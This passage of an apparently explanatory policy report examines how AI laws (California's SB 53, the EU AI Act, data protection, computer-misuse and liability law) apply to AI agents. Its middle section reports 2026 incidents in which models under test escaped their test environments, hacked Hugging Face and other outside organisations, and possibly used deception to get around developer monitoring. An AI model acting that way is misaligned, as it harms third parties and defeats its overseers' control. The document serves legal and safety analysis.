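There are sensible reasons for setting a high threshold. A developer might have a million business customers. If one in 10,000 had a costly payment error each week, the state would receive 100 reports a week, and its emergency staff might miss a report about a biological weapon. Landlords can also recover their money under contract law, and the care home would have duties to its residents under health and safety law, whatever software controlled the heating.

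The EU sets no fixed threshold for deaths or damage, so a developer can't dismiss a risk just because it might kill 40 people instead of 51. But the definition of systemic risk still requires a significant impact on the EU market and harm that can spread at scale. Losses at one property company, or even a few dozen companies, wouldn't meet it. The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents cover smaller harms, but they apply only after an incident has happened and the developer has learned of it.

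### Duties that stop at the developer

The Denver agent's ability to send money comes partly from its model and partly from the password the landlord gave it. A frontier-model framework deals mainly with the model. The EU Code states that its safety chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk, "and not AI systems". The developer should take account of foreseeable tools and other software but doesn't have to inspect each customer's setup. The customer has no duties under the Code.

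Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the developer knows the most about the model, while the companies that build and deploy the agent know which tools it has and what people use it for. Some risks appear only when a particular model is combined with a particular set of tools, so nobody can finish the assessment before deployment. A developer could reasonably foresee that customers will connect its model to payment systems, but not that this landlord would use one login both to change a contractor's bank details and to release the payment.

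It still makes sense to give developers some of the work. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that one company can often prevent a problem in the model more reliably than thousands of customers can with their own safeguards. A developer that trains its model to refuse to help with nerve agents protects the users of every product built on it. But duplicate payments are easier to prevent in the payment system, and frontier-model frameworks place no duties on the company that runs that system.

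The EU Code provides a partial link by requiring developers to make it easier for customers and companies that build on their models to report serious incidents. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state. A Denver landlord would have little to report through either channel, because eleven payments for a roof are much less serious than the incidents these channels were designed for.

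### How SB 53 counts to 10²⁶

Legislators use training compute to identify the most capable models, but it may be a less reliable measure than they hoped. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A post quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that many of them used "considerably less".

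Whether this takes those models outside SB 53 depends on what Anthropic counted. The statute counts the computing power used for the first training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. If Anthropic left out reinforcement learning, its figures could be below the threshold while the legal total was above it.

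A common rule of thumb shows how much this can matter. It estimates the operations in a first training run as six times the number of parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). For a model with 200 billion parameters that learns from 20 trillion tokens, the result is

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵

That is above the EU's threshold but less than a quarter of California's. If the developer then used 8 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.04 × 10²⁶ and the model would count as a frontier model in California.

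backslashN reports that Anthropic clarified this point on social media and that its figures do include reinforcement learning and other later training. Most Claude models released in 2026 therefore probably fall below SB 53's threshold. A reply to the post notes that the largest ones could still be above it, because the claim was only about most models.

It isn't entirely clear how to add up the total. Developers often build a new version by continuing to train an old one, and the statute appears to count the computing power used for both. It doesn't mention the computing power a developer spends using a large model to write training material for a smaller one. That material could improve the smaller model a lot without bringing it any closer to the threshold.

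Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained only one model above the threshold. But the duties to assess catastrophic risks, publish transparency reports and report incidents apply only to frontier models. The statute merely encourages developers to report incidents involving other general-purpose models. Its whistleblower protections are broader, because they cover employees responsible for assessing catastrophic risks at a frontier developer when they report a catastrophic danger from any of its general-purpose models, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it.

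Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a lower training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as warning that a 10²⁶ threshold alone can miss capable models. He said that it had already left one incident, involving the AI platform Hugging Face, outside regulation. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. Anthropic deserves some credibility on this point because it is arguing for rules likely to cover more of its own products.

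A lower compute threshold could lead many developers to duplicate risk assessments that others have already done. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and many of them will presumably be well behind the best models by then. The EU can deal with this more easily than California because its legal test is about capabilities, and exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a developer can try to rebut.

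Neither number is likely to stay right for long. If the computing power needed for the same abilities fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2028. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but only the legislature can make them.

The thresholds also don't count the computing power a model uses while it works. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* found that measured abilities change when testers raise the limit on the computing power agents can use on a task. A landlord who pays for an agent to work on a problem for ten hours may get a more capable agent than one who pays for ten minutes, though both use the same model. The EU Code partly accounts for this by listing an increase in the computing power used during tasks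 among the reasons to update a model's risk report.

Despite these problems, computing power has practical advantages. Developers can estimate it before training begins, so they know in advance which duties they will have. A capability test needs a finished model, and people can argue about the score. But outsiders can check a company's arithmetic only if they have the figures, which the leading developers usually keep secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家. Until Anthropic published its statement in December 2026, a regulator relying on public estimates could easily have assumed that SB 53 covered most of the year's Claude models.

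## Which rules reached the 2026 break-ins by AI agents under test

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation left their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and Google reported similar events that year. These incidents involved some of the most capable models in the world and harmed organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. If frontier-model frameworks cover any harm short of a catastrophe, they should cover these incidents.

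Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports the state's claim that the attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Duties to report an attack normally begin when the company finds out, so any such duty would have begun late.

### Decision laws and sector rules

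Colorado's statute isn't in force yet, and it wouldn't have applied to the attack anyway. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI's agents in some incidents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. Those records are personal data, but nobody used them to decide whether the employees got a job or a loan. For the same reason, the attack falls outside California's regulations on automated decisions and Article 22 of the GDPR.

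The financial rules didn't apply either, because none of the developers was testing its models as a supervised bank or broker. If the agents had attacked a bank in Dublin, DORA might have required the bank to report a major incident within hours, but it would have required nothing from OpenAI. No sector regulator had a rule like the market access rule to control what leaves an AI developer's test environment.

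### Why SB 53 didn't require a report

SB 53 was written for large developers like OpenAI, but California said the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, work through the definition. Most of the incidents that a developer must report involve death, injury or enormous damage, and the attack caused none of these. That leaves deception of the developer, which has three conditions:

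- The model uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI's models may have done this, but they may also just have used every available means to finish their task.
- The deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it. This was arguably true, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment and doesn't seem to have planned for an attack on a real company.
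- The incident demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because an attack with limited costs and no injuries is a long way from 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The last condition was arguably met too, since a model that attacks an outside company by itself, without its developer noticing for days, is some evidence of what a more capable model might do. But reporting is required only if all three conditions are met, so a company that would rather not report needs a good reason to doubt only one of them.

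Arnold and Llerena's more basic objection is that a company often can't tell whether a model deceived it, or whether the risk has risen, until somebody investigates. A report is meant to prompt that investigation. Even a mandatory report needs to contain little more than the date and a short summary.

New York and Illinois will have the same problem. Their laws, which take effect at the start of 2027, shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition, as Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script*. They add that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition and that no federal law clearly requires companies to report a breakout.

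Companies have therefore largely chosen when to disclose break-ins. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

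Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have accepted the original draft, SB 1047, a broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report a model that acted autonomously without a user's request, but only if the incident "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI's lawyers could have raised much the same doubt about that condition. The bill's other duties would probably have mattered more. For example, before training a model, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down fully.

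### What OpenAI asked California to change

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes two main requests. Developers would have to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training or evaluation, and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development so that models couldn't get around internal controls.

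OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. This definition fits the Hugging Face attack, and the word "could" might also cover some failed attempts. It fits less well with a May incident at RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said its agents had used the site only to reach the internet for "harmless tasks" and to gather public information. If so, the amendment might not cover the incident, even though it caused disruption for volunteers and programmers.

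Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports a less flattering explanation for the request. Stronger safeguards are expensive, and Darren Kimura, a chief executive, said OpenAI's competitors may be less able to absorb the cost. This is a fair point about OpenAI's motives but a weaker objection to the amendment, because most of SB 53's duties already apply only to large developers and legislators could keep that limit.

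### What the EU counts as a serious incident

Developers of the most capable models have a broader reporting duty in the EU. Article 55 of the AI Act requires them to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The Act lists the harms that make an incident serious:

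| Harm | Did the Hugging Face attack cause it? |
|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to health | None reported |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | None reported |
| Breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | Arguably, if the agents reached personal data |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Arguably, if compromised systems or data count as property |

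Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably excludes the attack. The European Commission includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but its guidance isn't binding. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks the attack was reportable but future incidents may not be.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code of Practice, which makes a narrow reading harder for them to defend because it sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The Code also refers to "near misses", which the Act never mentions. Hennis (2026) explains in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that a near miss can oblige a signatory to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model. A near miss doesn't need its own incident report, so the AI Office might hear of one only months later, if at all.

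A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Independent security researchers made the incident public. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, says the Act required a report. Euractiv also presents the report as required but notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported. A four-day freeze on new accounts is hard to place in any row of the table, so it is too early to conclude that OpenAI broke the law.

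Accounts also conflict over a German-language website that OpenAI's agents took over. Hennis wrote on 8 September that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report about it, while Euractiv wrote ten days later that OpenAI hadn't reported it. The reports aren't public, so outsiders can't easily tell which account is right.

### Models that aren't on the market

The EU has a larger problem with unreleased models. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes "research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market. The Act also defines a model's provider partly as the company that places it on the market, so an unreleased model arguably has no provider to bear the Act's duties.

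The European Commission disagrees. It told Soares that a developer's duties begin with a model's main training run and last until the developer retires the model. This reading has some support in the Act's preamble, under which developers should evaluate the most capable models before their first release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation, built around concepts such as "placing on the market".

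The exclusion has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act uses to mean planned trials of a system outside a laboratory. OpenAI planned a laboratory test, and its models attacked Hugging Face by accident, so the exception may not apply. The Act may therefore impose more duties on a company that carefully arranges a trial with real users than on one whose models accidentally attack outsiders, which would be odd.

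The Commission may have a better argument for some of the models involved. Arnold and Llerena describe only one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack as unreleased. If the other was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI had continuing duties to assess and reduce the model's risks, although the company could reply that it was running a test version. A developer that ignores an attack during testing can also hardly claim to have assessed the risks properly once it releases the model or a close successor.

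The duties began to apply in 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* notes that these powers took effect days after the Hugging Face attack.

The AI Office soon sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information because it judged the documents they had handed over voluntarily insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026), which broke the story, raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment.

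The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the research exemption. The Commission also wants to know whether the agents hit any organisations based in the EU.

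If the Commission wins that argument, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, but those powers suit these incidents less well. An unreleased model has no customers to recall it from, and Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer could say it had shut one model down and was using another. He suggested that regulators specify the precautions they could require, such as cutting off internet access until a developer has fixed the problem.

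### Data protection

The dispute about unreleased models does not arise under data protection law, which applies to the handling of personal data whether or not the software is on sale. In October 2026 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about how they test and deploy agents, according to 商傳媒's *AI代理自主性惹議 英國監管機構要求十大開發商強化數據保護* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The Institute is a government body that tests companies' models, so its inclusion suggests that the ICO is interested in whoever runs a test. This matters for incidents like Google's, where an outside laboratory ran the test.

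Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO also asked organisations to submit evidence by 20 November on how they manage the risks of agents. It is making enquiries and has not announced that any developer broke the law over the break-ins.

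Data protection law is also limited, because it covers only personal data. Fischer and Presta report that most of the known attacks exposed none. If an agent copies a company's source code or takes its website offline, the ICO may have no reason to get involved.

### Computer misuse

Breaking into somebody else's computer is normally a crime, but the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. OpenAI apparently didn't intend its models to attack anyone, which makes the law difficult to apply. Fischer and Presta conclude that when AI systems act by themselves, there is no clear responsible party.

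The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) is trying to get around this with California law. It sued OpenAI on 29 September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST wants a court order to stop the agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

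Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains the suit's legal theory. California's computer crime law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system "or causes" it to be accessed. Since January 2026, a section of the state's Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm".

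That section removes a defence, but LASST must still show that OpenAI acted knowingly, which is difficult if the company found out days afterwards. The earlier incidents may help LASST, because a company that has seen its agents reach outside systems before has less excuse for being surprised. The section also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", which here is LASST, not Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

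### Civil liability

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a broader case against OpenAI on 16 November. The state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, a long-established claim against conduct that endangers or obstructs the public, and of competing unfairly by misleading people about its testing. Neither claim depends on SB 53's definition of an incident. The suit appears to be the first by a US state over the attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which cites the BBC.

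According to California's complaint against OpenAI, the company told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, which may be true but is also a reason to sue other developers.

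The state is asking for $2,500 per violation, so the penalty depends heavily on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If each of a million misled users were one, it would be $2.5 billion. The state also wants an order requiring OpenAI to stop the harm. Such an order could require better safeguards before the next test, and would do more than a fine to protect the next company in Hugging Face's position.

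These suits are the best evidence so far for the view that existing law is already mostly sufficient. Bonta sued OpenAI without a new statute on AI agents. But no court has yet ruled on whether claims under existing law apply, and the case began four months after the attack.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will probably help less. It lets individuals claim compensation for defective products, including software, but a company like Hugging Face can't use it to recover its own losses. The directive also covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Gori pointed out to Soares that a manufacturer can argue a product left its control against its will, which raises the question of what the developer did to prevent that.

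### If an ordinary company's agent did the same

All these incidents happened while developers, or laboratories working with them, were testing models, so they are weak evidence about the agents that ordinary companies use. A model that is practising attacks is more likely to attack something than one that is answering emails. It is also hard to tell from the 80 incidents how often agents go wrong without knowing how many tests were run. OpenAI would have lost control in one of every 125 tests if it had run 10,000, or one of every 125,000 if it had run 10 million.

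The law would apply differently too. If the Denver company's agent couldn't find an invoice and broke into the roofer's accounts to get it, nobody could claim an exemption for unreleased models, because the agent is already on sale. But the model's developer might never hear about the break-in, and frontier-model frameworks don't require the landlord to report it.

If the same thing happened in Britain and the accounts contained personal data, the landlord would be mostly responsible. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, tells businesses that data protection duties rest with them, and mostly not with the company that built the tool. California's ban on blaming the AI would also apply to a landlord in California, because it covers people who merely use a system.

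The roofer could sue for negligence and might well win if the landlord had given the agent access it didn't need. In Denver, that lawsuit could be the first time anyone with legal authority asked what the agent could access.

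## Proposals to close the gaps: what a rule should attach to

Legislators who want someone to check an agent's access before the agent does damage must decide what the duty attaches to. The duty could attach to a particular use of AI, a capable model, the company that develops the model, or an agent's power to act. Legislators could also add no duties and leave the courts to decide who pays for harm. The choice matters more if existing AI rules leave agents out, and two groups of researchers have tried to measure how much they do.

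### Two attempts to measure the gap

In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) scored six regimes. Four were the EU's AI Act, India's data-protection law, China's rules on AI services, and American federal and state law. The other two were voluntary frameworks: the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001.

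They divided an AI system into eight layers. Four are classical: the source data, the documents the system retrieves, the model, and its output. The other four matter more for agents: memory, the agent's planning and delegation, its actions, and the feedback those actions generate. A regime scored 0 on a layer if it had no provision covering it, 1 for indirect or voluntary coverage, 2 for a general duty, and 3 for a specific, enforceable duty aimed at that layer.

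The average score was 1.9 on the classical layers and 1.0 on the agentic ones. Planning and delegation scored lowest, at 0.3, with four of the six regimes at zero. Darapaneni and colleagues found no regime that requires each action an agent takes to be authorised. In their running example, a system reads chest X-rays at a clinic without a doctor and may order follow-up tests. If it ordered a test for a patient whose notes recorded that she had declined one, the company could have complied with every applicable rule, and those rules would not have prevented the mistake or even led to a record of it.

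The scores are the authors' own reading of the rules and, as they put it, "not a measurement". They give a reason for each one so that readers can change it and recalculate. The 24 scores for the classical layers add up to 45, and the 24 for the agentic layers add up to 23. Changing one score therefore hardly changes the gap, and closing it would require raising nearly every agentic score by a point.

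But the scores don't follow the scale consistently. NIST's framework is voluntary, so it should score at most 1 on any layer, yet it has a 3 for both the model and its output. Capping both voluntary frameworks at 1 lowers the averages to 1.5 and 0.9, which shrinks the gap by about a quarter. A single score also hides differences between industries. American law got 1 for actions because of its controls on trading, but those controls would deserve a 3 for a stockbroker and a 0 for a landlord.

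*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) works from risks instead of layers. Staff at Eticas, an audit firm, compared eight categories of risk by hand with 18 laws, standards and research catalogues, recording whether any risk in a category closely matched something in each document. Bias and fairness had close matches in 12 documents. Agentic AI had close matches in five and weaker ones in two, including the EU's AI Act. Galdon Clavell and colleagues attribute this gap to timing, since legislators and standards bodies finished the binding frameworks before or just as agents became common.

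Timing can't be the whole explanation, because environmental harm is not a new subject and only four documents had close matches for it. Four of the 18 documents are technical standards on narrow topics such as privacy and transparency, so nobody would expect them to cover agents. The method is also coarse, since a single matching risk fills a cell.

The two studies disagree about the same texts. Galdon Clavell and colleagues found nothing on agents in ISO/IEC 42001 and a weak match in the AI Act. Darapaneni and colleagues gave the ISO standard a score of 1 and the AI Act a score of 0 on planning and delegation. Still, both studies found that AI-specific rules contain few duties about what agents do. Neither study counted contract, fraud or negligence law, so their findings don't show that the law as a whole has the same gap.

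### How five proposals would treat the Denver agent

The Denver company's agent ranks applicants, answers tenants' emails and pays contractors. The main proposals would affect these tasks quite differently:

| What the rule attaches to | Ranking applicants | Answering emails | Paying contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses | Yes, if the list includes tenant screening | Only if the list includes advice to tenants | Only if the list includes payments |
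| Capable models | No | No | No |
| Large developers | No | No | No |
| An agent's power to act | Partly, because permissions and logs don't make a ranking fair | Yes, if the agent sends emails itself | Yes, before the first payment |
| Harm, through liability | After discrimination | After a tenant suffers harm | After a loss, if someone else is legally responsible |

### Regulating uses

Wang, Barocas and colleagues prefer rules on uses and impacts partly because companies can redesign a technology to avoid a rule about it. When EU legislation on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, a method that may be at least as risky. Similarly, if a law covered only "AI agents", a landlord could switch to a simple script that was just as likely to pay the roofer eleven times.

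They also want regulators to look beyond the AI system at all the steps that lead to a harm. Someone with an AI-generated design for a biological weapon still needs materials and a laboratory, so governments can screen orders for the materials. For the roofing payments, the equivalent place to check is the payment system.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) object that use-based rules can burden huge numbers of people who pose little risk. They discuss a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect a person's access to jobs, banking and other services. A company that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm determines who sees the ad. Use-based rules also deal badly with dangers that come from training, such as a tendency to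 deceive, because customers can rarely detect them.

The job advertisement is mostly a drafting problem. Colorado's legislators dealt with much of it by excluding incidental influence. A rule limited to something specific, such as software that releases payments, would burden far fewer companies. For dangers that come from training, Wang, Barocas and colleagues accept rules based on technical features as a last resort, only when a technology-neutral rule is demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms. Help with biological weapons could meet all these conditions, but duplicate payments clearly wouldn't.

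Lists of uses still have a weakness, because somebody has to think of a use before it can be listed, and legislators tend to list the uses that have already caused complaints.

### Regulating models or their developers

Regulating the most capable models makes sense when the harm would be too large to repair and one developer's safeguards can protect everyone. Training compute is an increasingly poor guide to which models these are, so a rule might instead apply to models with dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that this would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. A company might prefer not to test whether its model can attack a power grid if finding that it can would trigger a long list of duties. They also ask whether dozens of small models working together are safer than one large model just because none of them crosses a threshold alone.

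A legislator could fix the incentive by making the tests compulsory, so that developers had to run them regardless of what they expected to find. But the law would still need to specify which developers it covered.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would select developers by their spending. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They see a frontier AI company as more like a bank than a drug maker. A failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after shipping it. Some of a frontier AI company's risks similarly don't come from any particular model. For instance, the company might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems.

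One proposal would have developers report regularly on new abilities and dangerous tendencies in any model they are training, storing or deploying, and report major decisions between those regular reports. Nobody would then have to decide whether an update counts as a new model.

Attaching duties to the developer fits the 2026 break-ins better than most existing frameworks do. The duties would apply to a developer's tests whether or not the model was on the market, a point that is unclear under the EU's AI Act. They would also cover models that a large developer had trained below California's compute threshold. SB 53 takes this approach only in part, because many of its duties depend on a particular model having crossed that threshold.

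A company could try to escape the rule by splitting its research budget among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and that there are so few frontier developers that an attempt would be obvious. They have more trouble with the objection that dangerous abilities will spread to cheaper models. If the cost of developing a given ability fell by two-thirds a year, an ability that cost $1 billion to develop in 2026 would cost about $37 million in 2029. They argue that the leading companies would still need special oversight, but concede that they have no very good answer for the rest.

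For the Denver agent, it makes little difference whether the law covers models or large developers. A start-up that rents a model and turns it into an assistant for landlords might spend $5 million a year, and the landlord spends nothing on AI research. Neither would have duties under either kind of law.

### Regulating what agents may do

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that rules that target individual models or systems will probably miss risks that arise when people use agents. They add that occasional checks aren't enough for a regulator to oversee a running agent or intervene when necessary. The natural alternative is to attach duties to the agent's operation.

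In the scheme Darapaneni and colleagues describe, a company would define what data an agent may read, what it may infer, which tools it may use and which actions it may take. Software outside the model would check each use of a tool against those permissions, and a log would record each action together with the information and instruction that led to it. Anita Srinivasan (2026), a law graduate, proposes also logging each time one agent hands work to another, and adding identity standards that connect each agent to its developer.

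Suppose the Denver agent receives the fraudster's email with "new bank details". If the agent is allowed to pay approved contractors but not to edit their accounts, the outside software rejects the change. The log shows that the instruction came from a stranger's email, not from the manager.

Permissions alone would do less to prevent the repeated payments to the roofer, because the agent has the authority to make each of the eleven payments. To catch the mistake, the outside software also has to compare each payment with earlier ones, and a law that required only a list of permissions would not require that comparison. Such a law would also not prevent an unfair ranking by an agent that has permission to rank.

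Requiring agents to identify themselves would help people who don't know whom to complain to. Scott Shambaugh could have learned who was behind the agent that attacked him, and Denver's roofers could have found out that most of their pointless requests for quotes came from a single product. An anonymous hobbyist could ignore the rule unless websites and payment companies refused to deal with unidentified agents.

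The obvious objection is that this would be burdensome. An agent that does forty tasks a day with 500 steps each would add 20,000 entries to its log every day, and nobody would read them. The log would also hold copies of tenants' letters about their health and debts, which is a privacy risk. And legislators would have to define "AI agent", which would leave the room for avoidance that Wang, Barocas and colleagues warn about.

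Attaching the duties to a few powers would solve much of this problem. A law could cover any software that can send money, delete records or change who has access to a building, however simple it is. The company would check those actions in advance and keep detailed records only of them. The landlord's simple script would have the same duties as the agent, so switching to it would not reduce them. Such a law would be close to a use-based one, since sending money for a business is also a use of software, so the two camps may disagree less about this case than it appears.

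Many companies may need these controls anyway. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) advises building in human oversight, logs and limits on agents' authority from the start, because early regulatory developments suggest that authorities will expect companies to govern and explain what their agents do.

### Relying on liability

An advantage of liability is that nobody has to predict how an agent will go wrong. A court decides after the harm who should pay, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to be careful. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) concludes that AI largely fits traditional tort law, the law on compensation for wrongful harm. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises the argument as a case for targeted refinements. Herbosch thinks AI's distinctive problems are limited to complex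 systems and systems that benefit third parties. The latter are presumably a problem because a developer that pays for every harm but earns nothing from those benefits might build too little.

Courts have begun to apply existing law to tasks like the Denver agent's. PYMNTS reports that an American court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, which sells recruitment software, on the theory that its screening tool had acted as the employers' legal agent, meaning someone who acts on their behalf. On that theory, Workday could be directly liable, and a company that sells tenant-ranking software might face a similar claim.

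In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, rejecting the defence that users can check the answers themselves (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). A Colorado court wouldn't have to follow that ruling, but a landlord would probably struggle to argue that a tenant should have double-checked an email from the landlord's own agent.

The roofing payments are a harder case because the company harmed itself, so no outside victim can sue. The company could ask the roofer to return the ten extra payments, but a claim against the agent's builder would depend heavily on a contract that the builder wrote.

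Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has sued several AI providers, as saying that firms like his can act almost like "private attorneys general" while Washington is gridlocked. It also quotes the law professor Ryan Calo, who doubts that courts will impose strict liability (liability without proof of fault) if they see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, a victim would have to prove that the company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is difficult while the industry is still working out what reasonable care involves.

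In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) also sees important gaps, especially for model developers.

Even clear law can be too weak if most victims never recover their losses. Suppose 1,000 landlords use the same agent, and each year 2% of them lose $48,000 each to duplicate payments. The builder could prevent the total loss of $960,000 with a check that costs $200,000. A builder that had to cover every loss would install the check. If only one in ten affected landlords recovers the money, the builder expects to pay $96,000 and saves money by doing nothing, at least until customers notice and buy a safer product.

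Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Regulation could also make liability work better. Darapaneni and colleagues note that certification under ISO/IEC 42001 can be evidence of due care in a negligence case. A legal standard for agents' permissions could provide more precise evidence, by showing a court what permissions a careful company would give an agent. But liability alone can't deal with the largest risks, because no company could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic.

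### Who answers when three companies are involved

Suppose a Denver tenant emails her landlord about a strange smell from her boiler. The landlord's AI agent misreads the engineer's report and replies that the boiler is safe. The tenant is then hospitalized with carbon monoxide poisoning, and her losses come to $300,000. One company trained the model, another built the agent, and the landlord connected it to the tenants' inbox. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the problem of "many hands".

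The company that trained the model will say that it couldn't have foreseen a boiler. Wang, Barocas and colleagues explain that courts usually limit liability to foreseeable harm, which is why telephone makers aren't liable for crimes planned over the phone. American product law also protects the supplier of a component unless, for example, the component was defective or the supplier played a substantial part in building it into the product. This protection depends on a court being able to tell the component from the product. Once a builder has adapted a model, it may be impossible to say which part of a mistake came from the original model.

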